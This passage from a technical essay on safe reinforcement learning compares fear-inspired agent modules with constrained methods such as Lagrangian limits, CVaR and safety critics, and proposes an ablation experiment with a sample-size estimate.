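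However, the filter and the Pavlovian bias choose actions differently. SQRL estimates the risk of each action, so its filter, unlike the Pavlovian bias, can identify when moving forward is the only way to escape.

#### Caution under uncertainty

A Lagrangian multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the budget. Fear can rise sooner, because ω responds to surprise and SAGE's score includes the world model's uncertainty. This is an advantage over a fixed penalty or a basic constraint when an agent enters an unfamiliar place.

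But constrained methods can also allow for uncertainty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic overestimates the danger of actions the agent has rarely tried, and Wendl and colleagues' algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of future cost. Both have much the same effect without an additional fear system.

Mixing risk and uncertainty in a single score can also weaken a safety limit. Suppose SAGE weights them equally and limits average fear to 0.2. While the world model's uncertainty is 0.3, the average predicted risk can be at most 0.1. After the model has learned more and its uncertainty has fallen to 0.1, the same limit lets the agent take an average predicted risk of up to 0.3. Separate limits on risk and uncertainty would prevent this increase.

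#### Knowledge from elsewhere

Some fear modules start with outside knowledge, such as the Pavlovian agent's built-in withdrawal actions or SAGE's expert. But a designer could supply the same information to a constrained learner. SQRL does this with a practice phase, in which the agent sometimes fails.

### Greater sensitivity to punishment

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues don't claim that a Pavlovian system is necessary, because greater sensitivity to punishment might have similar effects. They prefer the Pavlovian system partly because researchers know much more about the brain circuits for Pavlovian fear than about any circuit that scales punishments. That is a good reason to use it as a model of the brain, but it doesn't justify building it into a robot.

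In their T-shaped maze, ignoring discounting, an ordinary learner would prefer the painless reward of 0.1 to the reward of 1 if it multiplied the 0.5 points of pain on the way to the larger reward by more than 1.8. Discounting would lower that threshold. The fearful agents' preference for the smaller reward is therefore not evidence that fear does something a larger penalty could not.

The flexible weight ω is harder to reproduce with a constant multiplier because it changes as the agent learns. But a designer could make the sensitivity to punishment depend on recent prediction errors in the same way. Mahajan and colleagues did not test such an agent.

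#### Conditional value at risk

An agent can also become cautious by maximising conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of its worst outcomes. The parameter α sets the fraction of outcomes included. If α is 20%, the agent maximises the average of the worst 20% of possible outcomes and ignores the rest.

In the example of the two routes, suppose that a crash costs 40 points. The risky route then ends with 10 points on 90% of trips and −30 on the other 10%. Its average is 6, so an ordinary learner prefers it to the safe route's 5. But half of the worst 20% of its outcomes are crashes, so its CVaR is (−30 + 10)/2 = −10, and a CVaR agent takes the safe route. As long as α is at least 10%, the CVaR of the risky route is

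10 − 0.1 × (40/α)

This is the same as an ordinary average in which the penalty for a crash is 40/α points. With α at 20%, the agent behaves as if the penalty were 200 points. In this simple case, CVaR is equivalent to greater sensitivity to punishment. In tasks with many possible outcomes, the multiplier depends on which outcomes fall in the worst share, so a single penalty can't always reproduce the effect of CVaR.

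Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR could produce similarly safe choices without a Pavlovian system. However, they call CVaR "the correct solution to the wrong problem" because it optimises only the worst outcomes. They describe the Pavlovian bias as the wrong solution to the correct problem, because the agent aims for the best average outcome but its urge to withdraw interferes. They add that CVaR may not be the best explanation of why fear affects how quickly people react.

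Whether to optimise for the worst outcomes depends on the task. The average matters most for a delivery company with thousands of cheap robots, but the worst outcomes may matter more for a single rover on Mars. In both cases, an exact method has an advantage because the designer can state what it optimises, which is difficult with a reflex that interferes with another goal.

Focusing on bad outcomes doesn't guarantee safety during learning. A method that optimised its predicted worst-case performance had substantially more failures than SQRL, even though both had the same practice phase.

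### The missing comparison

To find out whether fear adds anything, researchers would have to compare it with a constrained learner that has the same information. Published experiments with safety critics come much closer to this than those with fear modules:

| Source | Penalised or constrained rivals | Same information for the rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues (intrinsic fear) | None | The plain learner got no danger labels |
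| Mahajan and colleagues (Pavlovian avoidance) | None | The plain learner got no withdrawal actions |
| *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (SAGE) | FNI-RL, which itself uses fear | FNI-RL had no expert |
| Rong and colleagues (Brain-SAD) | Other driving systems with constraints of various kinds | They did not share Brain-SAD's world model |
| Srinivasan and colleagues (SQRL) | CPO and a penalty based on the same critic | Yes, the same practice phase |
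| Bharadhwaj and colleagues (conservative critic) | CPO and a fixed penalty | Yes, the same failure signal |

Brain-SAD came close to providing the missing test. Its fear cost is a mixture of two parts:

Ψ = φ · ordinary cost estimate + (1 − φ) · fear score

The ordinary estimate comes from cost critics like those in other constrained learners. When Rong and colleagues removed the fear cost, they removed both this estimate and the fear score, so losing the ordinary estimate could explain some or all of the extra crashes. They could have measured the fear score's contribution by setting φ to 1, which would have removed only that score.

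A fuller test would give every version the same world model, expert, recorded data and penalty for an actual crash. The researchers would then add the features of a fear module one at a time:

| Version | What the comparison with the previous version tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty on predicted collisions, tuned over several sizes | – |
| Lagrangian constraint on predicted collisions | Whether an adjustable price helps |
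| The same, with a protected store of dangerous examples | Whether lasting memory helps |
| The same, with the model's uncertainty added to the cost | Whether caution in unfamiliar situations helps |
| The same, with a direct bias towards withdrawal | Whether acting on the choice itself helps |

Another version could add the fear penalty back to the reward when the agent leaves danger or crashes, using the potential described by Ng and colleagues. If this version also had fewer accidents, fear would be helping the agent learn faster. If the benefit disappeared, it probably came from penalizing crashes more heavily, which a larger crash penalty could also do.

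The tests would have to include dangers that become rare after early training, since that is when forgetting matters. They would also have to include new dangers that none of the versions had met. Researchers should count every accident, including those during practice, the expert's training and the search for good settings. They should also compare versions that earn similar rewards, because an agent can avoid most accidents by doing very little.

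Such a test would need far more episodes than most of these studies used. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent test episodes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Rong and colleagues' results for each method come from 450 training episodes.
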